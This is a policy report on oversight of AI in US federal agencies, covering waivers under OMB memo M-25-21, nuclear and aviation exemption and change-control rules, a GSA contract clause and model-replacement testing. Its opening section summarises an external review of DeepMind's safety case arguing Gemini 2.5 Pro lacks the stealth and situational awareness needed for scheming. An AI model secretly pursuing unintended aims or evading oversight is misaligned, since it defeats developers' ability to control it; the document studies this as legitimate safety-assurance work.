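Several critics are better than one only if they think separately. Two reviewers who each find 60% of the flaws will together overlook 16% if their misses are independent, but 40% if they share the same blind spots. Someone whose job is to find faults will find some in any safety case, so another person should decide which faults matter.

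### An outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026) shows what outside critics can find in a safety case for an AI model. It examines Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that an AI would need both stealth equal to that of the best humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm. It used tests to argue that the model did not have both.

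Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the work for three months, or about four person-months. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim beforehand and could comment on a draft. Each reviewer first read the case alone. The team then listed ways the model could cause harm, looked for defeaters at every step of the argument, and wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the original reasoning is inadequate.

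The reviewers found that basic information was missing. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so they used their own definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in one incident. DeepMind had not provided a model of the system, so it was unclear whether the case covered only the language model or also its tools, memory and safeguards. The case applied to "internal deployment", which could have meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. DeepMind also did not state how long the case would remain valid, even though developers were likely to be improving some of the abilities that DeepMind said the model lacked.

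The reviewers also challenged the idea that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent over four million orders in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. Neither event involved concealment, but both were accidents rather than sabotage, and the Knight Capital loss was below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm. Still, the CrowdStrike crash shows that one bad change can do enormous damage if it gets past ordinary controls.

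The tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model performed poorly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the dangerous abilities in real use.

The review does not show that Gemini was unsafe. The reviewers applied the standard for a deployment decision, but could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case for one or had written it only as research. They praised the case's clear structure and unusual openness about some of its weaknesses. They were also judging the value of their own review, but any reader can confirm that the case lacks definitions. The reviewers noted that in a closer exchange they could have sent the case back early and asked for what was missing.

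At four person-months each, a first round of review for the 445 high-impact uses in the 2025 federal inventories would take about 150 people working for a year. A simple tool should need much less time than a frontier model, and many agencies may use the same product, but even a quarter of that effort would require almost 40 full-time reviewers.

### Candidates for the federal role

No existing federal body combines independence, technical skill, access to the evidence and the power to refuse.

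| Candidate | Independence | Skill | Access | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board within the agency | Outside the project, but under the same leadership | Varies widely | Full access to the agency's records | Yes, if the agency's head backs it |
| OMB | Outside the agency, but part of the White House | Strong on policy and budgets, less so on testing AI | Can ask for agencies' records | Does not approve individual tools now |
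| Commerce Department's AI centre | Outside most agencies, but relies on cooperation from AI companies | Strongest on testing models | Mostly by agreement | None over other agencies' tools |
| Inspectors general | Strong legal protections, but the president can remove many of them | Strong on auditing, variable on AI | Legal right to their agency's records | None |
| A new body | Depends on the law and on who fills the seats | Would have to recruit | Depends on the law | Only if Congress grants it |

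An agency board would be the quickest to set up, because M-25-21 already requires large agencies to have an AI governance board under a senior leader. Its members know the agency's work and could refuse a tool on their own authority. Refusing would be hard if the agency's head had already promised Congress shorter waiting times. Adding members from other agencies would help a little, as long as the agency's leaders could not replace them.

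OMB has more authority over agencies than any other existing candidate, but it also wrote a policy whose title begins with "accelerating" the use of AI. Its reviewers would have to slow down some projects that their own office had encouraged. OMB could more easily confirm that a review had taken place than judge whether 3,000 test claims represented the public.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests advanced models, largely under voluntary agreements with developers. It could check a vendor's evidence once on behalf of every agency that buys the model. It would be less suited to judging whether disability officers catch errors at the end of a working week, and a company might cooperate less if the center could block its sales. An agency also can't rely on a reviewer's findings unless it can see what the reviewer checked. *The government's AI guardrails are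 taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that many details of a new federal process for advanced AI remained secret.

Inspectors general are better suited to checking afterwards, as the tax inspector general did when it found that IRS tools lacked testing records. An inspector general that approved a tool would later have to audit its own decision. The law bars these offices from taking over an agency's operating responsibilities. They are also not fully protected from political pressure. President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, and a federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the eight who had sued.

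A new body could be designed to have all four qualities, but it would need legislation, money and specialists who could earn more at an AI company. The safety board's troubles at DOE suggest that an agency that withholds evidence should be unable to get permission, and that the body should be able to keep working when seats are empty.

Different organisations can do the three jobs. The Commerce centre could check the vendor's evidence, and a senior official with no stake in the project could accept the remaining risk. The agency's board could grant permission for most tools, and an inspector general could audit a sample. The argument for requiring permission from outside the agency is strongest for tools that can deprive people of liberty, income or medical care, because those people have no say in the agency's decision.

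Whoever grants permission also needs a deadline and a rule for what happens if the deadline passes without a decision. With automatic approval, an agency could send a huge file to an understaffed reviewer and wait for the deadline to pass, while automatic rejection could let a backlog block a tool that makes fewer mistakes than officers working alone.

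## Who may waive the requirement

Most safety regimes allow a requirement to be waived in some cases, because the people who write a rule cannot foresee every situation. Nuclear and aviation regulators can exempt a particular plant or aircraft from a requirement. M-25-21 calls this a waiver and lets the agency that wants to use the AI grant it.

A waiver is easy to confuse with three other decisions. Suppose a rule required the disability agency to test whether officers catch the tool's wrong recommendations before the agency could use it. A waiver would let the agency skip the test even though the rule applies. Without a waiver, the agency might reach the same level of safety another way, for example by having a second officer decide each claim without seeing the recommendation. If the tool only sorted scanned pages by date, the agency could find that the rule did not apply. And if a hurricane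 had closed its offices, the agency might get an emergency authorisation to use the tool for two weeks and check the results later.

An alternative method should leave claimants as well protected as before. An emergency authorisation reduces their protection briefly, while a waiver or a mistaken finding that the rule does not apply can reduce it for years.

### Nuclear and aviation exemptions

The NRC's general rule on exemptions for reactors is 10 CFR 50.12. In the 2025 edition, which predates the wholesale revision of NRC regulations that an executive order called for that May, an exemption has to pass two tests. First, the law must allow it, it must not present an undue risk to public health and safety, and it must be consistent with the common defence and security. Second, at least one of six special circumstances must be present:

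1. In this case, the regulation conflicts with another NRC requirement.
2. Applying the regulation would not serve its underlying purpose, or is not necessary to achieve it.
3. Compliance would cause undue hardship, or would cost far more than the NRC expected when it adopted the regulation or than others in a similar position have to pay.
4. The exemption would benefit public health and safety enough to compensate for any loss of safety.
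5. The relief is only temporary, and the company has tried in good faith to comply.
6. Some other important circumstance, which the NRC did not consider when it adopted the regulation, puts an exemption in the public interest.

If a request relies only on the last of these, the NRC's senior staff official must consult the commissioners before granting it. The NRC can count hardship in a company's favour, but it cannot grant a request that would create an undue risk.

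In 2023 the NRC exempted the Diablo Canyon plant in California from a filing deadline. A reactor may run past the end of its licence while the NRC considers a renewal, but only if the owner applied at least five years before the licence expired. Pacific Gas and Electric had missed that date because it planned to close the plant, and then California decided it wanted the electricity. The NRC granted the exemption on condition that the company apply by the end of 2023, and the company still had to justify the renewal.

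The FAA may grant an exemption if it finds that this is in the public interest. Under its 2025 rules, the applicant explains how the public as a whole would benefit, and either why safety would not suffer or how the applicant would provide at least the same level of safety as the rule. The FAA normally publishes a summary and invites comments, usually for 20 days, but it can skip this step for good cause.

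Boeing's request for the 737 MAX 7 shows why early publication matters. The aircraft's anti-ice system could overheat the engine inlet and cause parts of it to break off. In late 2023 Boeing asked for an exemption until May 2026, so that the FAA could certify the aircraft before Boeing had a permanent fix. In the meantime, pilots would have had to remember to switch the system off before the inlet overheated. Pilots' unions and a senator objected. In January 2024, weeks after a panel blew out of a different MAX model in flight, Boeing withdrew the request.

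The FAA also makes two kinds of decisions that are not meant to lower the standard. A special condition adds a requirement for a design with a novel or unusual feature that existing rules do not adequately cover, such as the data networks on the Boeing 787. A finding of equivalent safety lets a manufacturer depart from the letter of a rule if other design features make up for it.

| Decision | Who asks | Who decides | The test | What the public sees |
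|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC exemption | Any interested person, or the NRC on its own initiative | The NRC | No undue risk, and a special circumstance | Normally the decision and its reasons |
| FAA exemption | The person or company that wants relief | The FAA | Public benefit, and no harm to safety or an equal level of safety | Normally a summary of the request, then the decision |
| FAA special condition | Usually nobody; the FAA acts once it learns of the feature | The FAA | Existing rules do not adequately cover a novel feature | The new requirement, normally with a chance to comment |
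| FAA finding of equivalent safety | The manufacturer | The FAA | Other features compensate for the departure from the rule | Generally a memorandum, and an entry on the aircraft's data sheet |

Both the NRC and the FAA allow people to depart from their rules in an emergency without first filing a petition. A nuclear plant may depart from its licence conditions if the public needs immediate protection and the plant's staff can see no permitted action that would provide it. A licensed senior operator must approve the departure, and if it breaks the plant's technical specifications, the company must tell the NRC within an hour. A pilot may break the FAA's flight rules as far as an emergency in the air requires, and must send a written report if the FAA asks for one.

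### The waiver in M-25-21

Under M-25-21, the Chief AI Officer may waive one or more of the minimum practices for a specific AI application or component, in coordination with other relevant officials. The officer must first carry out or obtain a risk assessment of that system in its context, then state in writing that meeting the requirement would either "increase risks to safety or rights overall" or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer may not delegate the decision.

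The safety ground for a waiver makes sense for some tools. Langevin describes a VA programme that uses a model to identify veterans at high risk of suicide so that clinicians can contact them. If the VA met every requirement except providing a way for the public to submit feedback, switching the model off might do more harm than leaving it on.

The operational ground is much looser because it does not mention safety. The disability agency's Chief AI Officer might decide that a three-month trial would be an unacceptable impediment while the backlog of claims grows. At 2 million claims a year, the agency would decide 500,000 in those three months. If the true rate of clearly wrongful denials were 1 in 100 instead of the promised 1 in 1,000, 5,000 people would wrongly lose benefits instead of 500. To grant an exemption on such terms, the NRC would also have to find that the risk was not undue.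 OMB requires a risk assessment but does not limit how high the assessed risk may be.

Langevin considers this ground more permissive than the Biden administration's standard. But that standard, M-24-10, offered the same two grounds in the same words, so any loosening has come from how agencies apply them.

The Chief AI Officer must report a waiver's scope, justification and supporting evidence to OMB within 30 days of granting or revoking it. The officer must also certify every year that the waiver is still valid, and reassess it if the conditions of use change significantly. The agency must publish a summary of each waiver and the reasons for it, or state that it has no waivers. If uses are too sensitive to appear in the public inventory, OMB still requires the agency to publish how many of them have waivers and how many requirements it has waived for each.

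The memo is not entirely clear about what an officer can waive. It refers to "the requirements in this section", which also contains the duty to report waivers, so a literal reading would let an officer waive the duty to report the waiver itself. OMB's reporting guidance supports a narrower reading, because it describes waivers as covering only the minimum practices. Even on that reading, an officer could waive the entire impact assessment, including its independent review and the signature accepting the risk.

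OMB does not require waivers to include a substitute safeguard or an end date. Some agencies have added their own limits. The National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to National Law Review. The General Services Administration sends requests to both its Chief AI Officer and a board of senior leaders.

Agencies seem to have published very few waivers. When FedScoop checked the inventories after the April 2026 deadline, most did not mention waivers, and the Energy Department was one of the few agencies with a waiver in use. That waiver excused a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review. The tool searches documents for lessons learned. The department had also classified it as not high-impact, in which case it did not need a waiver.

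There is no reliable government-wide count of waivers. Langevin found in March that Homeland Security and the General Services Administration had not disclosed whether they had any, while the Labor Department and a small agency that supervises offenders expected to have none. A low number could mean that agencies comply with the practices, fail to report waivers, or have easier ways to avoid the practices. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that waivers could become more common as agencies refine their approach.

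### Easier ways out

An agency can avoid some or all of the minimum practices without a waiver.

| Route | Who decides | The test | Who finds out | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver | The Chief AI Officer | Complying would raise overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations | OMB within 30 days, and the public through a summary | Yearly certification |
| Pilot | The Chief AI Officer | The programme is limited in scale and duration | The agency's central records, and normally the public inventory | None required |
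| Determination that a use is not high-impact | An agency official, whom the Chief AI Officer can overrule | The use does not meet the definition | The Chief AI Officer, OMB on request, and the public through a summary | None required |
| National security system | The agency, applying a definition in law | The AI is a component of such a system | Nobody, under M-25-21 | None |

For a pilot, the agency must apply the minimum practices "where practicable" and, when possible, let people opt in or out with enough notice to make an informed choice. The memo does not define "limited". If the disability agency piloted its tool on 5% of claims for a year, it would use the tool to decide 100,000 real claims. Agencies need pilots to produce some of the evidence that a safety case requires. But the disability agency could run the tool alongside its officers without showing them its recommendations,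 then compare the results, so that no one's income depended on an untested recommendation. A safety case rule could exempt such pilots and require a short case before any pilot that affects real decisions.

The exclusion for national security systems depends on what a system does. The legal definition covers systems used for intelligence, to command military forces, in weapons, or for other work critical to military and intelligence missions, and systems that hold classified information. It does not cover routine administration such as payroll. A disability tool could not qualify for the exclusion, but the memo might apply to a language model in one office and not to the same model in another.

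Agencies can also report that a practice does not apply. M-25-21 requires a chance to appeal only "when appropriate". AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which sorts the answers in OMB's data into common categories, counted 34 high-impact uses for which agencies treated an appeal process as not applicable. Agencies reported an established process for only 16 uses, were still setting one up for another 78, and did not answer for the rest. Some of the 34 may be justified, since one of the answers was that the law precludes an appeal, but none of these agencies had to show that a waiver ground applied.

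In addition to the 110 uses that agencies ruled out of the high-impact category, the same inventory lists 440 pilots, most of which would probably not have been high-impact anyway. If a safety case rule also exempted pilots and let agencies rule uses out of the high-impact category, they would have little reason to apply for a waiver.

### The hiring memo

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, has explained in detail how an agency can make such a determination. In an August memo, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, OPM director Scott Kupor told agencies that they may be harming efficiency and quality by failing to use AI in hiring (Kupor, 2026). OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, wrote that the memo was meant to help "overly cautious" agencies, FedScoop reported.

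Hiring is on OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact, so OPM's argument depends on whether the AI's output is a "principal basis" for the decision. When an AI tool summarises an applicant's file and recommends rejection, an official may independently review the evidence and evaluate the reasoning before adopting the recommendation. OPM says the official's review then justifies the decision, and the AI's output is generally not a principal basis for it. OPM applies this view to tools that screen résumés, check eligibility and explain why a candidate matches a job, and even to tools that score and rank candidates.

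Under OPM's memo, a person's formal approval is not enough to keep a use from being high-impact, because the test is what "in fact supplies the justification" for the decision. The use is high-impact if officials approve the AI's output without looking at the underlying record, or if an official's written reasons for a rejection merely restate the AI's. A score must be traceable to the agency's scoring plan and to the applicant's own answers. The agency must document its determination and, under OPM's model text, commit to reconsidering it if audits show that the reviews are not working as described. The memo gives OPM's view, developed in consultation with OMB, and M-25-21 prevails if the two conflict.

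These conditions may be hard to meet at the speed agencies want. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job. Reviewing each file properly for ten minutes would take about 167 hours, while reading only the AI's summaries, at a minute each, would take about 17. An official who does the full review satisfies OPM but saves little time beyond what the AI saves by pointing to the right page. If the official reads only the summaries, the tool becomes high-impact. If the official opens only the 50 files the AI ranked highest, the AI's ranking alone determines the outcome for the other 950 applicants.

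Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* that an Agriculture Department official has called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts. Froude (2026), an analyst at the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward, argues in the opinion article *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* that Homeland Security avoids the higher-risk label by pointing to human review, and that this defence rests on a fallacy.

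Anex-Ries thought OPM's memo was generally a positive step because it gave agencies clear instructions, but worried that a tool could strongly affect an outcome and still escape the minimum practices. The difficulty is partly circular, because whether a tool is high-impact depends on whether officials really review its output, but the duty to test and monitor the tool applies in full only if it is high-impact. OPM asks for sampling and quality checks on some of the tools. A safety case rule could go further and require an agency to show that its review is effective, such as through a trial with planted errors, before relying on that review to avoid the rule.

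### Homeland Security's broader waiver

A revised Homeland Security directive on AI took effect in September 2026. The directive lets the department's Chief AI Officer waive any of its requirements, including its bans on certain uses, according to Wilkinson's FedScoop article *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026). One ban covers improper large-scale monitoring or tracking of individuals, and predictions of their emotional state or future behaviour.

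Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a policy institute, called the clause "a loophole big enough to drive a truck through". Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology said that a rule with "its own off switch" is no rule. He objected that the officer could lift a ban without review by the privacy or civil rights offices, without notifying Congress or the public, and without setting an expiry date.

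The directive does require waivers to be consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy. The department's public defence of its practices has come from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), when FedScoop asked it about a $125 million contract for services that would enable monitoring of 1 million people. ICE said that its use of AI is subject to governance, documentation and reporting requirements, and that it would assess any AI used under the contract for consistency with the directive. That statement does not address the waiver clause, because a use with a waiver could be consistent with the directive.

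M-25-21 is government-wide policy, so it limits the clause, but how far depends on what the officer waives. If the officer wants to use a high-impact face recognition tool without testing it first, all of OMB's conditions apply, because testing is one of its minimum practices. The officer must have one of the two grounds, make a written determination based on a risk assessment, coordinate with other relevant officials, report to OMB within 30 days, publish a summary and certify the waiver each year. These conditions largely meet Bowman's concern about notice to the public. His other points still apply, because M-25-21 does not require review by the privacy or civil rights offices, notice to Congress or a fixed end date.

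If the officer instead lifts the department's own ban on improper mass monitoring, M-25-21's waiver procedure does not apply, because M-25-21 contains no such ban. The officer would not have to satisfy either of OMB's grounds, report to OMB or publish anything about the waiver. The monitoring tool would still need the minimum practices if it was high-impact, and it would normally have to appear in the inventory. The Constitution and privacy law would still apply. An earlier version of the directive, as CDO Magazine described it in 2025, banned monitoring that was "unlawful or improper". An officer could permit lawful monitoring that the department had previously considered improper, but could not make unlawful monitoring lawful.

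The clause may matter most for intelligence work. The earlier directive covered the department's intelligence offices, but OMB's minimum practices do not bind them, and M-25-21 does not apply to AI inside national security systems. If the new version also covers those offices, a waiver for them could remove a safeguard that OMB's rules do not replace.

### Should the agency that wants the tool hold the waiver?

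The argument against letting the deploying agency grant its own waivers has five premises:

1. A waiver lets an agency run a system without some of the evidence or protection that the rule requires.
2. The agency gets much of the benefit of going ahead, while other people bear much of the harm if the system fails.
3. People with a stake in a decision tend to judge the evidence for it too favourably.
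4. The Chief AI Officer shares the agency's stake.
5. Someone without that stake could decide well enough and soon enough.

If all five are true, someone outside the agency should hold the power.

The first premise is true by definition, but the missing protection may be minor. Skipping the request for public feedback on a tool that inspects bridges is much less serious than skipping the tests. The benefit and the harm most clearly fall on different parties with tools such as the disability one, where the agency gets a shorter backlog and a claimant may lose an income. Agencies do suffer from lawsuits and scandals when their systems fail, though usually much later. Research on motivated reasoning supports the third premise.

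The Chief AI Officer is more independent of a project than its manager is, but much less independent than an outsider would be. The ban on delegation keeps the waiver decision away from the project team, and M-25-21 makes the officer responsible for compliance. But the memo also tells agencies to appoint an officer "to champion their agency's AI goals" and makes promoting adoption part of the job. The officer also works for the same leaders as the project manager.

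The strongest reply, which concerns the fifth premise, is that only the agency knows what would happen if it had to wait. If a required safeguard on the VA's suicide-risk model failed on a Friday evening, VA clinicians would know how many veterans they could contact without the model, but an outside reviewer would have to ask them. The reviewer might also be too cautious, since people are more likely to blame a regulator for harm caused by a tool than for less visible harm caused by a delay.

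This is a good reason to let the agency act first in an emergency, as nuclear operators and pilots may, but a weak reason to let it keep a waiver for years. The VA could explain over the weekend why the model had to keep running, and someone else could decide the following week whether it still had to. The agency is the best source of facts about urgency, but the NRC and the FAA also get most of their facts from the companies they regulate and still make the decision themselves. Most missed requirements are not emergencies anyway. Agencies had a year to prepare for the April 2026 deadline, and many of the practices were already in the 2024 memo.

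### Four remedies

Outside approval addresses the conflict of interest most directly. Not every waiver needs it, but it matters most when an agency relies on the operational ground to waive the requirement for a tool that can take away someone's liberty, income or medical care. An outside body can still be lenient, as OMB was in late 2024 when it gave agencies more time for most of their riskier uses, so it needs a test to apply as well as independence. The NRC's ban on undue risk would be a good start, together with a duty to consider the harm of not using the tool.

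Under M-25-21, the officer has to certify each waiver every year, which can become a routine signature. If waivers instead expired after 90 days, the tool would have to stop unless the agency made a new case for it. The disability agency would decide about 500,000 claims in 90 days, compared with 2 million in a year. An agency could still renew a waiver repeatedly, so each renewal should need approval from someone more senior or more independent than the last approver.

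Publication takes little effort, and it lets outsiders compare an agency's reasons with what they know about the tool. The FAA normally publishes a request before deciding on it, when objections can still change the outcome, but M-25-21 requires only a summary of a waiver after the agency has granted it. Advance notice would not suit an emergency or a secret investigation. When an agency withholds a tool from its public inventory, readers see only a count of waivers, so approval from outside the agency becomes more important.

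A substitute safeguard protects people while the waiver lasts. In its model waiver for hiring tools, OPM asks agencies to describe the "compensating controls" that remain in place and to state how long the waiver will last, although OMB requires neither. For instance, until its trial is finished, the disability agency could let the tool recommend approvals and send every other claim to an officer who does not see the tool's output. The agency would save less time than it hoped and might wrongly approve some claims, but no one would lose benefits on the tool's recommendation. If the substitute protects claimants as well as the trial would have, the agency needs only a finding of equivalent safety, not a waiver.

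The four remedies can be combined by making the conditions depend on how long a waiver lasts. In an emergency, an agency could waive a requirement for two weeks, but it would have to report the waiver to the outside body within a day and use a substitute safeguard where possible. To extend the waiver, it would need outside approval, with a published reason and an end date.

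## When a change should require fresh approval

Soon after a regulator or an agency board approves a safety case, the system it describes starts to change. The vendor updates the model, engineers fix faults and managers give staff more work. An agency would put off useful repairs if every change needed fresh approval, but without any new approvals, the original would eventually apply to a tool that no longer existed. Change control is the set of rules for deciding which changes need fresh approval.

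### The reactor test

The NRC has a rule for this, 10 CFR 50.59. It lets the operator of a reactor change the plant or its procedures without asking first, as long as the change stays within certain limits. The operator compares the proposed change with the plant's safety analysis report. A change that would alter the technical specifications, which are operating limits attached to the licence, always needs approval. According to eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, any other change needs approval only if it would do at least one of eight things:

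1. Make an accident that the report analyses more frequent, by more than a minimal amount.
2. Make a malfunction of important safety equipment more likely, by more than a minimal amount.
3. Make the consequences of an analysed accident more than minimally worse.
4. Make the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally worse.
5. Create the possibility of a type of accident that the report does not cover.
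6. Create the possibility of a malfunction with a result that the report does not cover.
7. Exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material, such as the metal tubes around the fuel.
8. Depart from the method of calculation that the operator used to show that the plant is safe.

Suppose an operator wants to replace its cooling pumps. If the new pumps move as much water and break down no more often, the operator probably wouldn't need fresh approval. But if the same software controlled all of them, one programming error could stop them all at once. If the report had considered only the loss of one pump at a time, the operator would need approval, however reliable each new pump was.

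The rule also covers changes that involve no equipment. The report describes how people run the plant, including assumptions about what staff will do in an emergency and how quickly. An operator that wanted to allow its staff twenty minutes for a step instead of ten would have to apply the same test to that change.

The restriction on methods stops an operator from making a riskier plant look safer by switching to a more favourable calculation. An operator may alter part of a method if the results are conservative or essentially the same, and may adopt a different method if the NRC has approved it for that purpose. NRC staff explained in 1997 that an operator has to analyse the old plant and the changed plant with the same valid method.

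The operator decides whether a change passes, but must record why. It keeps records of changes to the plant until the licence ends, and at least every 24 months it sends the NRC a report summarising each evaluation. The NRC can therefore check the operator's judgement, though perhaps long after the change. The rule sets no numerical limit for a "minimal" increase. The operator also compares each change with the latest safety analysis report, which already includes earlier changes, so several minimal increases could add up to a large one.

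The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposed rule of July 2026, would loosen the test. An operator could use calculated risks for the whole plant, such as the frequency of core damage, to show that an increase under either of the first two criteria is minimal. The change would still have to preserve safety margins and layers of backup protection. An operator could also adopt a new method of calculation without asking the NRC, if the NRC had already approved the operator's programme for checking such methods and the new one passed. The NRC argues that computer models have improved greatly since it last rewrote the test in 1999, and that operators now have to seek permission to use better ones. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the wider proposal removes "unnecessary conservatism", according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing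 revamp* (2026).

Neither amendment has taken effect, so the eight criteria still apply in December 2026. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gave 26 February 2027 as the expected date of the final rule. In June, the NRC (2026) issued a guide that describes an acceptable way to consider risk when evaluating changes at any type of reactor.

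### Changed aircraft designs

Under the 2025 edition of the FAA's rules, a change to an aircraft design is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operation or anything else relevant to airworthiness, and major otherwise. A manufacturer can approve minor changes through a procedure acceptable to the FAA before it submits any data. For a major change, it must show that the altered parts and the areas they affect comply with the regulations. If the change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate almost the whole aircraft again, the manufacturer needs a new type certificate.

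The FAA must also decide which edition of the regulations applies. A changed aircraft normally has to meet the latest one. The manufacturer can use older rules for changes that are not significant, for parts that the change does not affect, or where meeting the newer rules would add little safety or be impractical. A change is significant if, among other things, the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold.

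Boeing certified the 737 MAX as a change to a design the FAA first approved in 1967. The FAA let the plane keep an older style of crew alerting system because Boeing argued that meeting the newer standard in full would be impractical. Sorting changes by importance does not help if the people who do the sorting never hear about them. Key FAA engineers, for example, did not hear about it when Boeing expanded the MCAS software.

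The question about assumptions would transfer well to AI, because a good safety case lists its assumptions. In the disability example, the agency assumes that no officer decides more than 12 claims a day. If a manager raised the limit to 16, anyone could see that the assumption had failed, even though the software had not changed.

### Change plans approved in advance

The maker of a medical device normally needs a fresh review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for machine-learning software, whose maker may want to retrain it several times a year. In December 2022 Congress authorized the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. The maker can then make the changes described in the plan without a new submission.

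The FDA finalised guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024. Under the guidance, a plan should describe the intended changes, set out a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. Suppose a company sells software that flags possible strokes on brain scans, and expects to retrain it when hospitals buy new scanners. Its plan would specify where the new scans will come from, how the company will retrain the software, which scans it will set aside for testing, and how many strokes the new version may miss. If the retrained software misses more than that, the company cannot release it under the plan. If the company later wants the software to detect tumours as well, the plan does not cover that change and the ordinary rules apply.

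A plan like this makes the company choose a test before it knows the result, so it cannot pick whichever test the new version passes. But the company has to know in advance what sort of change it will make, so it can plan for scans from a new scanner but not for a kind of model that nobody has built yet.

The NRC's proposal on calculation methods follows similar reasoning, since the agency would approve the process for checking models instead of each new model. The NRC cites separate 2023 FDA guidance on the credibility of computer models as the most prominent step in this direction. However, the NRC rejects a single process for all models and would require one tailored to each calculation method.

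### What M-25-21 leaves open

M-25-21 has a similar idea, called a significant modification. This is a change to an AI tool, or to how an agency uses it, that makes earlier evaluations or documentation misleading. One strength of the definition is that, like the reactor rule, it covers changes in people's work as well as in machinery. Raising the officers' caseload could therefore qualify.

Agencies must reassess a tool after a significant modification, but OMB does not specify who decides whether a modification is significant. An agency's own procedures could leave that decision to the project manager who asked for the update.

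The definition also does not say how large a change must be to count as significant. If the file records that a fraud tool agreed with investigators on 94% of closed claims, and the updated tool agrees on 92%, officials could disagree about whether the old figure is misleading. They cannot judge this without testing the new version, but the duty to reassess begins only when a modification is significant. An agency that does not test an update may therefore never learn that it should have reassessed the tool.

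The memo also does not settle whether the agency must stop using the tool in the meantime. It bans agencies from deploying high-impact AI before testing and assessment. A cautious agency would treat a heavily modified tool as a new deployment and keep it out of use until the assessment was finished, but a less cautious one could argue that it had already deployed the tool and was only updating its documentation.

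A reactor operator has to evaluate a change before making it, and if the change fails the test, the operator has to wait for the NRC's approval. M-25-21 needs a rule like this more than a better definition. Even a vague threshold gives some protection if an agency has to apply it in writing before switching to the new version.

### The General Services Administration's contract clause

An agency cannot evaluate an update in advance unless the vendor gives it notice and access. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, covers both in clause GSAR 552.239-7001. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 and overrides conflicting terms of service. The law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that it applies when the government buys a large language model, or a product in which one is a material feature, and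 the model receives or produces government data. GSA planned to add the clause to the Multiple Award Schedule, its catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts, in November.

The clause does not cover tools that don't involve a language model, such as a fraud score that uses simple statistics. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that contracting officers may add the clause to existing contracts but do not have to. GSA issued the clause as a deviation from its acquisition regulation, so it is policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking.

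The vendor must notify the government within seven calendar days of a material change that materially increases bias in the model's output, weakens its safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, or makes its answers less accurate or truthful. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, a blog post that recommends the clause's structure to private buyers, points out that the seven days run from when the vendor identifies the change, so the government gets no advance warning. At 2 million claims a year, the disability agency would decide about 38,000 claims in those seven days, on top of any it decided before the vendor noticed the problem.

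The vendor may also miss a problem that matters to the agency. If it tests an update only on news and business documents, it will not detect or report a decline in the quality of psychiatric note summaries.

When a vendor plans to withdraw or replace a model, it must make reasonable efforts to give the agency access to the successor and its documentation alongside the old model. The minimum period is 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. Zava cautions that the phrase "reasonable efforts" does not guarantee that access.

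These duties are weaker if another company controls the model. The toolmaker then has five business days to pass on that company's notice, and must use best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it becomes available. Zava gives a recent example of such a notice, in which Anthropic told developers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, 61 days later. A toolmaker that used all five business days would have given its customers 54 days' notice, and would have needed part of that time to adapt its own product.

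The government can also run its own automated tests on the system as its staff use it, which is valuable because a vendor's demonstration may use different settings or leave out the agency's instructions to the model. The vendor must make best efforts to provide the tools needed for these tests. The government may suspend use of the model at any time, whereas a June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor satisfactorily addressed the performance problems.

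The clause gives an agency the means to check a new model and to stop using it, but does not require the agency to do either. A change control rule for federal AI would have to add that requirement.

### Replacing the model in the benefits tool

Suppose the disability agency's vendor announces that it will replace the model in version 4. The agency's safety case lapses if the vendor replaces the model, so the agency has to find out how the new model compares with the old one.

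An error here means a recommendation to deny a claim from someone who clearly qualifies. The old model makes this error on 1% of claims. If officers miss one error in ten, the agency wrongly denies 2,000 people a year because of the tool's errors, the maximum its safety case allows. If the new model's error rate is 1.5% and officers miss the same share, the number rises to 3,000. The agency therefore needs a test that can detect a difference of half a percentage point.

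The simplest test gives each model its own random sample of closed claims. A common standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of reporting one when none exists. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates, the number of claims needed for each model is roughly:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

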